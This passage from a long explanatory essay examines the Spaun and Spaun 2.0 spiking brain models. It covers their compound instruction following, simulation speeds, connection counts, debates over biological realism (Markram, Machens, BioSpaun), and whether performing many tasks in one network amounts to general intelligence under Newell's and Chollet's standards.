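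This flexibility makes the number of tasks hard to state. Eliasmith calls it "a little bit weird to count tasks", since each new set of instructions could count as another one. His total of twelve treats all instruction following as a single task. (Whether following an instruction amounts to learning a new task is a separate question.)

### One compound instruction, step by step

In the simplest of Eliasmith's demonstrations, Spaun 2.0 sees a list once and then answers several questions about it. The original Spaun needed to see the list again before each question. In another demonstration, Spaun 2.0 adds 3 to every number in a list, writes out the new list and answers a question about it.

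The most complex one combines rule induction, question answering and arithmetic. The answers imply that the list was 4, 7, 2.

| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the pattern in 1 → 3 and 2 → 4 | Add 2 |
| 2 | Give the digit in position 2 of the list | 7 |
| 3 | Apply the pattern from step 1 to the list | 6 9 4 |
| 4 | Apply the pattern to the position asked about in step 2 | 4 |

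Spaun's usual vector operations can produce all four results. Comparing ONE with THREE and TWO with FOUR gives the same vector both times:

T = ADDONE ⊛ ADDONE

For the second step, the network unbinds the list with P2 and gets SEVEN. The third step needs only one binding for the whole list, because T combines with each term separately:

T ⊛ (P1 ⊛ FOUR + P2 ⊛ SEVEN + P3 ⊛ TWO) = P1 ⊛ SIX + P2 ⊛ NINE + P3 ⊛ FOUR

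The last step applies T to the position in the question, 2, rather than to the digit found there, 7. The original Spaun uses different vectors for the position P2 and the number TWO, so binding T with P2 would not give FOUR. The network has to bind T with the number from the question instead, since TWO ⊛ T is FOUR.

All of these operations existed already, but the original model had no way to keep T while it answered an unrelated question and then retrieve T when an instruction referred to it.

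Eliasmith considers this the model's most sophisticated behaviour. The 30-second video of it shows one successful run, and he gives no success rate. Reliability matters more here than in single tasks because errors carry forward. A wrong pattern in the first step would spoil the third and fourth. Even if the four steps were independent and each worked 90% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 66% of the time.

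### Hours of computing for one second of behaviour

The original Spaun took about 2.5 hours to simulate one second and used about 24 gigabytes of memory. Eliasmith and his co-authors ran it on two computing clusters, Orca and Kraken, the only machines available to them that could load it.

That speed helps explain why many of the 2012 results rest on a few runs. The list memory test used 40 runs at each of four list lengths. At Spaun's usual pace, showing the images for all 160 runs takes 504 seconds of simulated time, or 1,260 hours of computing, not counting the time the arm spends drawing. Showing the images for the 60 trials of the bandit task takes at least 36 seconds of simulated time, or 90 hours of computing.

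In December 2014 the laboratory was looking for someone to run its models on supercomputers. Eliasmith (2014), in *Postdoc Position in Large-scale Brain Modeling*, names IBM's BlueGene as an example. By 2017, better software and an ordinary graphics processor had done a great deal without one. Gosmann and Eliasmith (2017), in *Automatic Optimization of the Computation Graph in the Nengo Neural Network Simulator*, timed the version of Spaun with almost 4 million neurons on a computer with two processors and one graphics card:

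| How they ran the model | Time for one simulated second |
|---|---|
| Standard Nengo | 8,926 s |
| Standard Nengo with their optimisation | 1,886 s |
| Nengo's OpenCL version, on the main processors | 286 s |
| Nengo's OpenCL version, on the graphics card | 66 s |

OpenCL is a programming system that lets software use all of a processor's cores or the many small units of a graphics card. Even the slowest run of Spaun 2.0, a much larger model, took no longer than the original Spaun had on a cluster.

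Nengo breaks a simulation into small operations, such as copying a few numbers from one place in memory to another. Spaun had 996,917 of these, scattered across memory, and a slow Python loop went through them at every time step. Gosmann and Eliasmith's optimisation algorithm finds operations of the same type, moves their data into one continuous block and merges them. It can't merge two operations if one needs the other's result. This reduced the number of operations to 161,161.

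The faster simulation needs 31 gigabytes of memory instead of 12, and the model takes 2,891 seconds to build instead of 1,760. The faster speed makes up for the extra building time after 0.16 simulated seconds.

The same tests suggest that most of the running time went into organising the calculations rather than simulating neurons. Nengo can also compute the model's functions exactly, without neurons, and in standard Nengo this took 7,723 seconds, only 13% less than with neurons.

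If each simulated second took 66 seconds to compute, the list memory test would take about nine hours instead of 1,260. That is fast enough for proper experiments but too slow to control a robot, which would require the model to run in real time.

### Real time and the number of connections

SpiNNaker, a machine built at the University of Manchester, simulates neurons in real time on a very large number of small, low-power processors. However, it is poorly suited to the Neural Engineering Framework, which Spaun uses. According to Mundy's *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*, a model like Spaun would originally have taken up vast portions of the machine and still run more slowly than a brain.

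Mundy developed three techniques to solve this. The first reduces the memory, computation and communication that the framework needs, so that a central component of Spaun runs on a twentieth as many processor cores. The second adds a few cores to reduce traffic between processors, which makes it feasible to run that component in real time. The third shrinks the tables that direct messages around the machine, which could not otherwise route a network as large as Spaun.

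Mundy concludes that SpiNNaker can simulate Spaun in real time, 9,000 times faster than before, with room for much larger models. The comparison is with 2012, when each simulated second took 2.5 hours, or 9,000 seconds. Mundy reports savings for a core component, which is weaker evidence than a timed run of all eight tasks. Eliasmith, speaking about Spaun 2.0 in 2023, still wished for efficient platforms that could run such models in real time.

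A simulator can save so much because the framework's connection weights are highly redundant. Two groups of 1,000 neurons have a million weights between them. If the groups represent a 16-dimensional vector, the computer can calculate these weights from 16,000 decoder values and 16,000 encoder values instead of storing each one.

This may also be why sources disagree about how many connections Spaun has:

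| Source | Version | Connections | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliasmith's 2023 talk | Original | 7.5 billion | 3,000 |
| *BioSpaun* | Original | 8 billion | 3,200 |
| Stewart and Eliasmith | Original | 60 billion | 24,000 |
| Eliasmith's 2023 talk | Spaun 2.0 | 20 billion | 3,200 |

*BioSpaun* (Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo, 2016), which describes a version of the original with more detailed neurons in some areas, gives the figure of 8 billion. Even 7.5 billion separate weights would fill 30 gigabytes at four bytes each, more than the whole model occupied in 2012. The modellers therefore calculate the number of connections, and the result depends on what they count. The two lower figures fit better with Spaun 2.0. If the original had 60 billion connections, its successor would have a third as many despite having more than twice as many neurons.

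### Spaun 3.0

The next version of Spaun was at an early stage in 2025. In October 2024, Eliasmith advertised for a researcher to help build it (*Postdoc Position*, Eliasmith, 2024). In June 2025, he announced a webinar and said that his laboratory was "starting to build" Spaun 3.0 (*An Open Discussion on Building Next-Generation Large-Scale Brain Models*, Eliasmith, 2025). The tasks were evidently not settled yet, because he asked other researchers which behaviours and tasks would be most compelling to include and which would allow the most interesting comparisons with neural data.

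Another advertisement from the University of Waterloo, which closed in September 2025, lists the planned components of Spaun 3.0 as spiking deep neural networks, motor control, probabilistic inference, navigation, perception and cognition. Navigation and probabilistic inference would take the model well beyond lists of digits. By early December 2026, the laboratory had apparently not published a paper on Spaun 3.0 or its code.

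## Whether Spaun is a model of the brain

Spaun's neurons send spikes, its parts are named after brain areas, and some of its errors resemble human ones. Neuroscientists have disagreed from the start about whether these features make it a model of the brain.

Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, told a reporter in 2012 that Spaun "is not a brain model." According to Science News' *Simulated brain mimics human quirks*, he thought Spaun ignores important neural properties and is therefore unlikely to reveal anything about the brain's mechanics. His own plan was to start from those properties. Five months earlier, Markram (2012) had argued in *Scientific American* that a detailed digital brain could stand in for a real one in autism research and drug trials, and that researchers might simulate the whole brain by 2020. Spaun's neurons have no ion channels, the pores that let current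 through a neuron's membrane, and many drugs act on these channels.

Christian Machens, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, took the other side in a commentary that *Science* printed with the paper, the opening of which is reproduced in the blog post *Modelo computacional del cerebro humano* (2012). Machens argues that copying the brain's parts and connections from the bottom up fails to capture its essential function, which is complex behaviour. Engineers can build cars and computers only because they know how these work, and he writes that we can likewise build a brain only if we know what each area computes and how its neurons do it. He told Science News that Spaun captures what we know about the brain so far, and added, "In that sense, I think it's a breakthrough."

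Spaun draws on research by both men. One of its four synaptic time constants, for GABA, comes from a paper that Markram co-wrote in 2000. The supplement cites Machens's work on monkey neurons to support the design of Spaun's memory.

Their verdicts partly answer different questions. Datteri and Laudisa (2016), in *Large-scale simulations of brain mechanisms*, distinguish five ambitions behind the phrase "biological accuracy":

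- describing the brain at very fine levels
- simulating very large numbers of neurons
- producing a rich range of behaviour
- using complex models of single neurons
- implementing the best available theories of the brain

Markram judged Spaun mainly by the first and fourth, whereas its designers pursued the third and fifth. He was right by his own standard, but that does not settle whether Spaun correctly explains how the brain works.

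### What is missing

Eliasmith and his co-authors concede that Spaun lacks many brain areas and that even the areas it includes have too few neurons. For example, it has no hippocampus, which people need to form lasting memories of events. A single cortical neuron in Spaun can also both excite and inhibit other neurons, although Eliasmith's laboratory had a method for avoiding this.

A year after Spaun appeared, Rasmussen and Eliasmith wrote in *Modeling brain function* (2013) that current efforts "fall short of the target of whole-brain modeling". So their laboratory does not claim to have simulated a whole brain, although headlines about "a simulated brain" suggested that it had.

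An omission counts against Spaun only if it affects what the model is supposed to explain. Spaun has no hippocampus, which probably matters little for recalling a list within seconds but would matter for recalling it the next day. Spaun also lacks many other features of the brain, such as glial cells and most neurotransmitters, and nobody knows how much adding them would change its behaviour.

### How well the neurons match real ones

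The group compared its simulated neurons with real ones in four main ways:

| Comparison | Biological data | How the group judged the match |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns that visual neurons respond to | Macaque visual cortex | By eye |
| Rhythms during a memory delay | Macaque parietal cortex | By eye |
| Irregularity of spikes | Usual range for cortical and subcortical neurons | By number |
| Spikes in the ventral striatum | Rats learning from reward | By number, in a smaller model |

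For the first comparison, the supplement shows a sample of the patterns that neurons in the model's first visual layer respond to, next to a sample from monkeys. Both contain small striped patches that vary in angle, width and position. The group used the same analysis for both but gives no measure of how similar they are. The model neurons come from a separate spiking version that the group made for the comparison. In the Spaun that performs the tasks, the first visual layer runs on ordinary arithmetic. Several other learning methods also produce striped patches when trained on photographs of nature, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the brain learns in Spaun's way.

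The second comparison uses spectrograms, which show how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency over time. While a macaque holds something in memory, the activity of its neurons shifts towards higher frequencies, mainly in the gamma range of roughly 30 to 80 cycles per second. Spaun's working memory shows a similar shift and brief low-frequency pulses at the start and end of the delay. In his chapter for general readers, Eliasmith writes that Spaun "exhibits the same spectral power changes" as the monkeys. The published evidence is two pairs of pictures, one of single neurons and one of population averages. The match may also simply result from fast, regular firing in the model during the delay. A neuron that fires regularly 60 times a second produces a rhythm at 60 cycles per second, so such firing would add high frequencies whether or not the brain's rhythms have the same cause.

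For the third comparison, the group measured the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their average. A neuron that fires like a metronome scores 0, and one that fires at random with a steady average rate scores about 1. Real neurons generally score between 0.5 and 2. The group recorded seven parts of Spaun during rapid variable creation:

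| Part of Spaun | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior temporal cortex | 1.26 | 1.11 to 1.41 |
| Prefrontal cortex (information decoding) | 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| Working memory areas | 0.98 | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Striatum | 2.83 | 1.85 to 4.12 |
| Output of the basal ganglia | 1.48 | 1.00 to 2.12 |
| Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (rule finding) | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.52 |
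| Supplementary motor area | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

Eliasmith and his co-authors write that five of the seven areas are consistent with real neurons. But only four areas have averages within the range for real neurons. Six areas qualify if the confidence interval only has to overlap that range.

Even a score within the range can be misleading. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes exactly 10 milliseconds apart, pauses for 110 milliseconds and repeats the pattern. The average interval is 20 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 30, so the neuron scores 1.5, although its firing is perfectly predictable. The group acknowledges that the measure is blunt and that, on closer inspection, Spaun's neurons fire more regularly and faster than real ones. Earlier models built with the same methods had reproduced realistic variability and firing rates, but they needed more neurons than the group could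 practically simulate in Spaun.

The evidence for some of the parts is stronger. Spaun's action selector comes from the model the group tested against spikes recorded in rats. Its working memory is based on a 2006 circuit that reproduces the varied activity of single neurons in monkeys remembering a touch. According to the supplement, extensions of that work account for over 95% of the variance in a population of 800 cells. These results make the parts more credible but do not test how Spaun connects them, which is its main contribution.

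### Four constants and many other choices

According to the *Science* paper, the four measured synaptic time constants control the timing of Spaun's responses. Eliasmith and his co-authors conclude that the model is consistent with data from single cells and behaviour "without fitting".

The four constants do constrain the model. The group had earlier shown that moving them outside their measured ranges spoils the match with biological timing. The group also could not adjust them for each task, because they are the same throughout Spaun. This makes the match with human counting times more impressive than it would be if counting had its own speed setting.

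However, the claim covers only timing, which also depends on the architecture. The accuracy of Spaun's answers depends on other parameters, such as the number of neurons in each group and the number of dimensions in its vectors. The supplement says that changing these would systematically change the error rates, but that the researchers have not worked out the relationship in detail. The designers also chose the rules for each task, the method for building the number vectors, the rate at which memory fades, and which brain area does which job.

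Many of these choices were conventional, and some had support from earlier experiments, so they shouldn't all count as settings that the group could adjust to fit the data. Still, ten independent yes-or-no decisions about the architecture allow 1,024 different models, all with the same four time constants. If many of those models would also have matched the human data, the match is only weak evidence for the one the group chose.

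In principle, the group could build the alternatives and compare them, but Gerstner, Sprekeler and Deco (2012) explain why this is hard for large models. A mathematical theory can describe how a simple model behaves at every setting, whereas a simulation can only sample some of them. The 2012 simulations ran so slowly that the group could sample very few.

### When a method can implement almost anything

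The Neural Engineering Framework makes a good fit harder still to interpret, because it can implement many different algorithms. A modeller could use it to build a list memory with separate slots instead of Spaun's shared one. Both memories would use spiking neurons and could recall a short list, so Spaun's success at recall does not show which one the brain uses.

Eliasmith and his co-authors reply in the supplement that Spaun's structure is "an independent hypothesis about neural organization". This is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss Spaun because of the method, which would be like rejecting a good weather model because its programming language can also express bad ones.

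But the reply also means that the framework's successes elsewhere cannot support Spaun's particular structure. Testing that structure requires evidence that would look different if a rival hypothesis were true. A good candidate is the prediction about neural activity that distinguishes Spaun's shared list memory from one with separate slots. In his chapter, Eliasmith calls this "an excellent test" of Spaun's assumptions and says that researchers were testing several of the model's predictions. A clear result in its favour would be stronger evidence for Spaun than success on another task.

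Spiking neurons also impose some limits that the equations alone lack, such as the saturation that Choo's list memory needed to match human recall.

### BioSpaun and the effects of a nerve poison

In 2016, Eliasmith, Jan Gosmann and Xuan Choo responded to Markram by putting more detailed neurons into Spaun, and called the result BioSpaun. Each detailed neuron has nine types of ion channel and 20 compartments, which represent the cell body and parts of its branches. The cell model is a reduced version of one with several hundred compartments, and the group considers it about as complex as the neurons in Markram's recent simulations.

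They replaced only some of Spaun's neurons with detailed cells. In one version, these were in the inferior temporal cortex, the top of the visual hierarchy. In another, they were in the part of the frontal cortex that keeps track of the current task. Digit recognition stayed at 94%, and counting and list recall did not observably change.

They then simulated tetrodotoxin, the poison found in pufferfish, which blocks the sodium channels that neurons need to produce spikes. Eliasmith and colleagues report these effects:

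| Location of the detailed cells | Sodium channels blocked | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Visual area | 50% | Little loss of accuracy in reading digits |
| Visual area | 72% | Accuracy falls to chance, or 10% |
| Frontal area, counting | About 20% | Slower answers, and often none at all |
| Frontal area, list recall | About 20% | Performance at chance after the first two items |

In the frontal area, both failures happen because the model loses the current task from its memory. By then it has usually drawn a few digits in list recall but nothing in counting, where it draws only the final answer. One change in the cells can therefore produce two different symptoms.

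The frontal area probably tolerates less poison because it works as a memory. Neurons in the visual area pass a signal on, so a 5% loss weakens the signal once. In a feedback memory, the losses accumulate. At Spaun's NMDA synapses, a 5% loss makes the contents fade with a time constant of one second, while counting to five takes about two seconds.

BioSpaun answers part of Markram's criticism by showing that Spaun's methods also work with complex cells, and that a modeller can trace an effect from ion channels to behaviour. But the group added the detail in a way that limited its effect. It recalculated the connections to suit the new cells, and it strengthened synapses far from the cell body so that their signals would arrive at about the right size. BioSpaun's neurons do little of the computation that real neurons may perform in their branches.

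The drug results also haven't been compared with results from animals. Eliasmith and colleagues call them preliminary and say much work remains to check them in living brains. The designers chose how many neurons each area has and how accurately its feedback works, and the doses at which performance fails depend on both. The difference between the two areas is therefore a more useful prediction than the exact percentages.

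The results without the drug support Eliasmith's general position better than they support this particular model. If complex cells make no difference to counting or list recall, simple cells are enough to explain those tasks, at least in a network designed like Spaun. Besides tying large models to behaviour, Eliasmith's laboratory wants methods, like those used in BioSpaun, that let researchers vary the level of detail, because no single level is right for every question.

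### What kind of explanation Spaun offers

Philosophers of science have mostly agreed with Eliasmith about the value of simplification. Colombo (2016), in *Why build a virtual brain?*, rejects any "generic ideal of biological realism" because the detail a model needs depends on its purpose. He thinks most large simulations teach scientists more about computers than about brains, but he names Spaun as a promising exception. Datteri (2020), in *Biological accuracy in large-scale brain simulations*, goes further, arguing that a simulation can serve its purpose in brain research without being biologically accurate.

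The neuroscientist Eve Marder, who advised the American BRAIN Initiative, thinks the plan to build a huge model of the brain misunderstands what models are for, according to Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures*. The blog post *I will take a human brain with that please* (gkreiman, 2013) compares a complete copy of the brain to Jorge Luis Borges's fictional map, which is useless because it is as large as the territory it covers.

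These arguments justify leaving things out of Spaun, but they don't show that its designers chose the right things to omit. Miłkowski (2015) argues in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* that an explanatory model should include all the causes relevant to the phenomenon and leave out the rest. Modellers therefore have to say precisely what they want to explain.

Miłkowski argues that Blue Brain had no such target because it was unclear whether the small block of rat cortex it simulated has a function of its own. He sees the project as an environment in which researchers can build explanatory models. One of these models simulated the electrical signals that electrodes pick up in the tissue around neurons. Researchers had assumed that these signals mainly reflect synaptic and passive currents, but the simulation showed that currents through active ion channels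 dominate. Spaun could not have produced this result because its simple neurons have no such channels.

Spaun aims to explain rapid switching between tasks. Miłkowski rates it as at best a "how-plausibly" explanation, meaning that it fits much of what is known about the brain's parts but nobody has shown that the brain works this way. He considers it only a sketch as a model of the whole brain, because it has almost no long-term memory and cannot move its eye or shift its attention.

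He also finds the target too vague. The group never specified what human task switching looks like, so it is unclear which results would count against the model. For example, people find it hard to switch away from a strongly activated task. Under the rules Stewart and colleagues published, a new task code in Spaun replaces the old one, so the model should switch equally fast whatever it was doing before. If it does, it lacks a known feature of the ability it was built to explain. The group could check this by timing the same task after different preceding tasks, which would test Spaun's central claim better than its scores on the separate tasks do.

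### Today's rivals

The detailed approach has not produced a model of the whole human brain, which Markram had hoped for by 2020. The model that his group published in 2015 has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners announced a far larger simulation, of a whole mouse cortex, on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million detailed neurons, about four times as many neurons as Spaun, and 26 billion synapses. Its builders want to use it to study diseases such as epilepsy and Alzheimer's. The announcement described its size and detail rather than any task it can perform.

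Simulations with simpler neurons have reached human scale. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, describe one that Wenlian Lu and colleagues ran on more than 14,000 graphics processors, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It had about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with the up to 10,000 that Wang and Aimone estimate for a real brain. Lu's team fitted the model to brain scans of people at rest and during a visual task. Wang and Aimone call the simulation an important milestone but say that such experiments can only "paint the brain in broad strokes". Brain scans average over many thousands of neurons, so very different circuits could produce the same scan. Wang and Aimone also expect that adding learning and realistic branches to the neurons would greatly increase the computation needed.

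The most serious alternative to Spaun starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of an adult fruit fly's entire brain in *Nature*. It has more than 125,000 neurons and uses the same kind of simple neuron as Spaun, but its connections come from the map rather than a designer's hypothesis. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed further predictions by using light to activate neurons in live flies.

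This result weakens Markram's objection, because a model with very simple neurons revealed something about a brain's mechanics. It also sets a higher standard for Spaun, whose predictions about individual neurons have had no comparable test. But the fly model has so far explained feeding and grooming, not anything like list memory or reasoning, and nobody has mapped every connection in a human brain. Anyone who wants to explain how people remember a list or find a rule still has to start with a hypothesis about what the brain computes, as Eliasmith's group did.

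## Whether many tasks in one network show general intelligence

"General intelligence" usually means either breadth, which is competence across many kinds of task, or learning ability, which is how efficiently a system learns new tasks. Spaun has some breadth, with eight tasks in the 2012 model and twelve in its successor, but very little learning ability.

Eliasmith and his co-authors claim neither in the *Science* paper. They describe Spaun's achievement as "one of coordination" and concede that the model cannot learn completely new tasks and that its knowledge extends little beyond digits. This leaves open what such coordination is evidence for.

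### Newell's case for one model of many tasks

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the best-known argument for building models like Spaun. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1973) complained that the findings of experimental psychology were not building towards a general theory. Researchers discovered one phenomenon after another and turned each into an either-or question, such as whether people have one memory store or two. Each answer had its own small model, and nobody combined the models.

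Newell thought the models lacked a control structure, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. Without one, a theorist can invent a new method for every task and so explain almost any result. His main example was Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's influential theory of memory. It described the memory stores precisely but left out the control structure, so it needed a separate model for each task.

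One of Newell's remedies was to build a single system that performs a diverse collection of small experimental tasks. Spaun fits this description well. Its basal ganglia provide a control structure for all eight tasks, and its designers could not give each task its own memory. Suppose every task needs three adjustable settings. Eight separate models would have 24 settings, while a single model that uses the same three for every task can match far fewer patterns of data by luck. Newell also pointed out that different control structures predict different response times and memory loads, so enough varied tasks could show which structure people use.

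But he required his single system to take in the instructions for each task as well as perform it, and the original Spaun does not take in instructions. The code A3 only labels a procedure that the designers had already installed. Spaun 2.0 comes closer, because it can follow a series of instructions.

Newell developed the idea in lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). He wanted a better theory of the human mind. His argument supports Spaun as an attempt at such a theory, but it doesn't imply that a system that performs many tasks is intelligent in either sense.

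### Lists of criteria

Counting tasks is a crude way to judge a unified theory, so others listed what such a theory should explain. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere condensed Newell's lists into twelve criteria, which they called the Newell test. The criteria include flexible behaviour, operation in real time, a vast knowledge base, natural language, learning, development, evolution and a plausible basis in the brain. Anderson and Lebiere graded classical neural networks and their own theory, ACT-R, on each criterion.

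Nobody seems to have published such grades for Spaun, but some are easy to guess. It would do well on the brain criterion and fairly well on the real-time one, since its counting speed is within the human range. It would fail five of the twelve criteria: natural language, vast knowledge, self-awareness, development and evolution.

In *How to Build a Brain*, Eliasmith proposed a different list, the Core Cognitive Criteria. Four concern the structure of representations, such as whether a system that can represent "the dog chases the boy" can also represent the reverse. Five concern performance, including memory, robustness and adaptability. The last two concern the theory's scientific merit, namely how many kinds of data it relates to and how few special assumptions it needs.

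Eliasmith's architecture does much better on this list than on the Newell test, partly because the list favors what vector binding does well. Adaptability is only one of the eleven items, so a theory that explains little about learning can still do well overall. Eliasmith chose the criteria and scored his own theory on them, a conflict of interest that Anderson and Lebiere also had with ACT-R. Both lists are useful for finding gaps in a theory, but a total score depends as much on the choice of criteria as on the theory.

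Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) give a more independent judgement in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*. They argue that the cortex consists of many different building blocks rather than one circuit repeated everywhere. They write that, among existing models, Spaun "arguably comes closest" to an integrated theory of how the cortex is organised at a scale between single cells and the whole brain. They list it alongside a program that learned to play Atari games and a network with an external memory, and conclude that "none of these go far enough".

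They object that Spaun relies on a single mathematical framework, whereas they want a catalogue of distinct neural mechanisms. They also say it is unclear whether the brain has the precise connections that vector binding requires, and they discuss three rival explanations of binding. They value Spaun's integration as a step towards a theory of the cortex, but they make no claim about how intelligent Spaun is.

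### How much of the breadth the designers supplied

Spaun's designers chose the tasks, wrote the rules for each and supplied the vocabulary, so the number of tasks may reflect their effort more than any property of the network. Few people would call a phone intelligent because it has a calculator, a dictionary and a chess program, even though these programs share a processor and a memory much as Spaun's tasks share its cortex.

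In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this objection. He argues that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can effectively give a system any level of skill, so he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) adopt this standard in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, writing that "crystalline skill at any number of tasks is not intelligence". Eliasmith has therefore co-written a paper whose standard for intelligence gives no weight to the number of tasks Spaun performs.

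In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The full version also weights each task by its value and averages over different courses of training. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system already contains. Chollet defines the quantities using the lengths of the shortest programs that produce a solution. No general procedure can calculate these lengths, so researchers can only estimate the quantities.

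Under this formula, knowledge supplied by the designers lowers a system's score. Suppose two systems master a task with a difficulty of 10. The first starts with 9 units of relevant knowledge and needs 1 unit of experience, so it scores 10 / (9 + 1), or 1. The second starts with 1 unit of knowledge and needs 4 units of experience, so it scores 10 / (1 + 4), or 2, which is twice as high even though it needed four times as much experience.

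### Chollet's definition applied to the eight tasks

For each task, the table separates what the designers supplied from what Spaun acquires while it runs.

| Task | Supplied by the designers | Acquired during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Copy drawing | Visual network; 50 digits paired with pen movements | The look of one digit |
| Image recognition | Visual network; a pen command for each digit | The identity of one digit |
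| Reinforcement learning | Three choices; a learning rule | Which choice pays best |
| Serial working memory | Position vectors; memory circuits | The items of one list |
| Counting | Number vectors; a rule for when to stop | One total |
| Question answering | List memory; two kinds of question | One answer |
| Rapid variable creation | A method for comparing pairs | A rule that links two strings |
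| Fluid reasoning | The same method | A rule that links neighbouring items |

In five of the tasks, Spaun takes in new information but does not get better at the task. After it recalls a list, for example, it knows that list but is no better at recalling lists. Copy drawing and image recognition require it to handle unfamiliar handwriting, which is a limited kind of generalisation, but its skill at this was complete before the experiment began.

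Reinforcement learning is different because Spaun's behaviour improves through experience, but Spaun learns very little. Identifying the best of three choices requires at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. The best choice differs in each of the three blocks of 20 trials, so the whole run requires less than 5 bits.

The two tasks that involve finding a rule are the best evidence of Spaun's learning ability. Spaun needs very little experience, only three worked examples in rapid variable creation and two complete rows in fluid reasoning, but it starts with a lot of prior knowledge. The designers encoded the digits so that every step from one digit to the next is the same vector, which means much of the solution is built in before Spaun sees any examples. When the rule is a whole-number step between −9 and 9, Spaun has to distinguish only 19 possibilities, which takes about 4.2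 bits of information.

People also start with prior knowledge. An adult who takes Raven's test already knows that 3 follows 2, and an adult who recalls a list in an experiment already knows how to recall lists. By Chollet's definition Spaun has little intelligence, but it could still explain how an intelligent adult uses skills learned long ago.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process. The case of Henry Molaison, known for most of his life as the patient H.M., supports this doubt. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he still scored above average on an intelligence test.

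Molaison could solve unfamiliar problems as long as he kept them in mind. Spaun does the same on a very small scale when it finds a rule, applies it and then loses it as its memory fades. A definition of general intelligence that required lasting learning would therefore exclude too much. But even without that requirement, Spaun's other tasks don't show general intelligence, because they involve no unfamiliar problems.

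### Cases that nobody wrote in

A defender of Spaun could reply that it handles cases its designers never entered. For the fluid reasoning task, the designers did not store the rule "add one". Spaun infers a rule from the examples and applies it to digits outside them.

The reply is correct, but the designers fixed the kinds of rule Spaun can find. It can only relate neighbouring items, so it could not discover a rule that involves a sum, however many examples it saw. A more general learner would at least sometimes notice that its kind of rule was failing and try another kind.

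Spaun 2.0's ability to follow instructions is a stronger reply. A single instruction can give the model a pairing that nobody had built in, such as responding with an 8 when shown a police car. Instructions can also be combined into sequences. If each of three steps can be any of the model's eleven other tasks, there are 11³, or 1,331, possible sequences, which the designers did not program individually.

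These sequences recombine existing operations. A user could get Spaun 2.0 to do an unfamiliar task such as multiplication only by breaking it into steps the model can already perform, so the user would supply the method. Recombination is still valuable, since people do much the same when they follow a recipe or the rules of a new board game. It shows more flexibility than performing a fixed list of tasks, but less than acquiring a new operation would.

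The laboratory could measure how far this flexibility goes by freezing the model, asking people outside the group to write tasks in its instruction language, and counting how many it performs correctly. The published demonstrations don't measure this, because the people who chose them knew what the model could do.

### Networks that learned their tasks

Other researchers have trained networks to perform many tasks, so the designers specify less by hand. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues trained one network on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. The simplest task is to respond in the direction of a stimulus. Others require the network to respond in the opposite direction, wait before responding, or compare two stimuli. An input signal specifies which task to perform, much as Spaun's task codes do.

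The researchers did not assign jobs to the network's units. During training, groups of units came to specialise in particular operations, and tasks that needed the same operation shared them. The network's codes for tasks also turned out to support a simple arithmetic:

opposite direction + (delayed response − immediate response) ≈ delayed response in the opposite direction

When the researchers combined the task signals in this way, the network could perform the fourth task without receiving that task's own signal. Spaun also treats rules as vectors, but only because its designers chose to. Yang and colleagues showed that shared parts and combinable rules can emerge from training, which Spaun cannot show.

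In 2024 Reidar Riveland and Alexandre Pouget went further, using 50 related tasks and instructions in ordinary English. A language model converted each instruction into a vector, which then guided a second network that performed the task. When the researchers tested the network on tasks withheld from training, giving it only the written instruction, their best models averaged 83% correct. A network that had learned a new task from feedback could also describe it in words well enough to guide another network.

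Spaun 2.0 still needs this kind of test. The result is limited, because the withheld tasks consist largely of elements that also occur in the trained ones, and the language model had learned from a huge amount of text. Like Spaun, the network therefore recombines existing elements. But it learned the elements and how to combine them, whereas Spaun's designers supplied both.

Spaun takes in images and draws with a jointed arm, while these networks' inputs and outputs mostly represent directions on a circle. Unlike them, it also stores ordered lists, counts, and answers questions about what it stored. It consists mostly of spiking neurons with measured time constants, so researchers can compare its response times with people's. The trained networks use simplified units and learn from error signals that travel backwards through the network, a method that few neuroscientists think the brain uses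 in that form.

A modeller can learn more about where coordination comes from by studying the trained networks. Spaun's explicit design helps with studying how neurons could carry out a particular sequence of steps, because its designers can say what each part does.

### Centaur and the prediction of behaviour

Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, covers far more of psychology than any of these models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments containing more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicts the next choice of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models do. It can also predict choices when the researchers change an experiment's cover story or structure, and on some entirely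 new kinds of task.

Spaun is a large advance in breadth by Newell's standard of one system for many tasks. However, its designers compared it with human data on only a few tasks, and for one of these they used 22 average scores.

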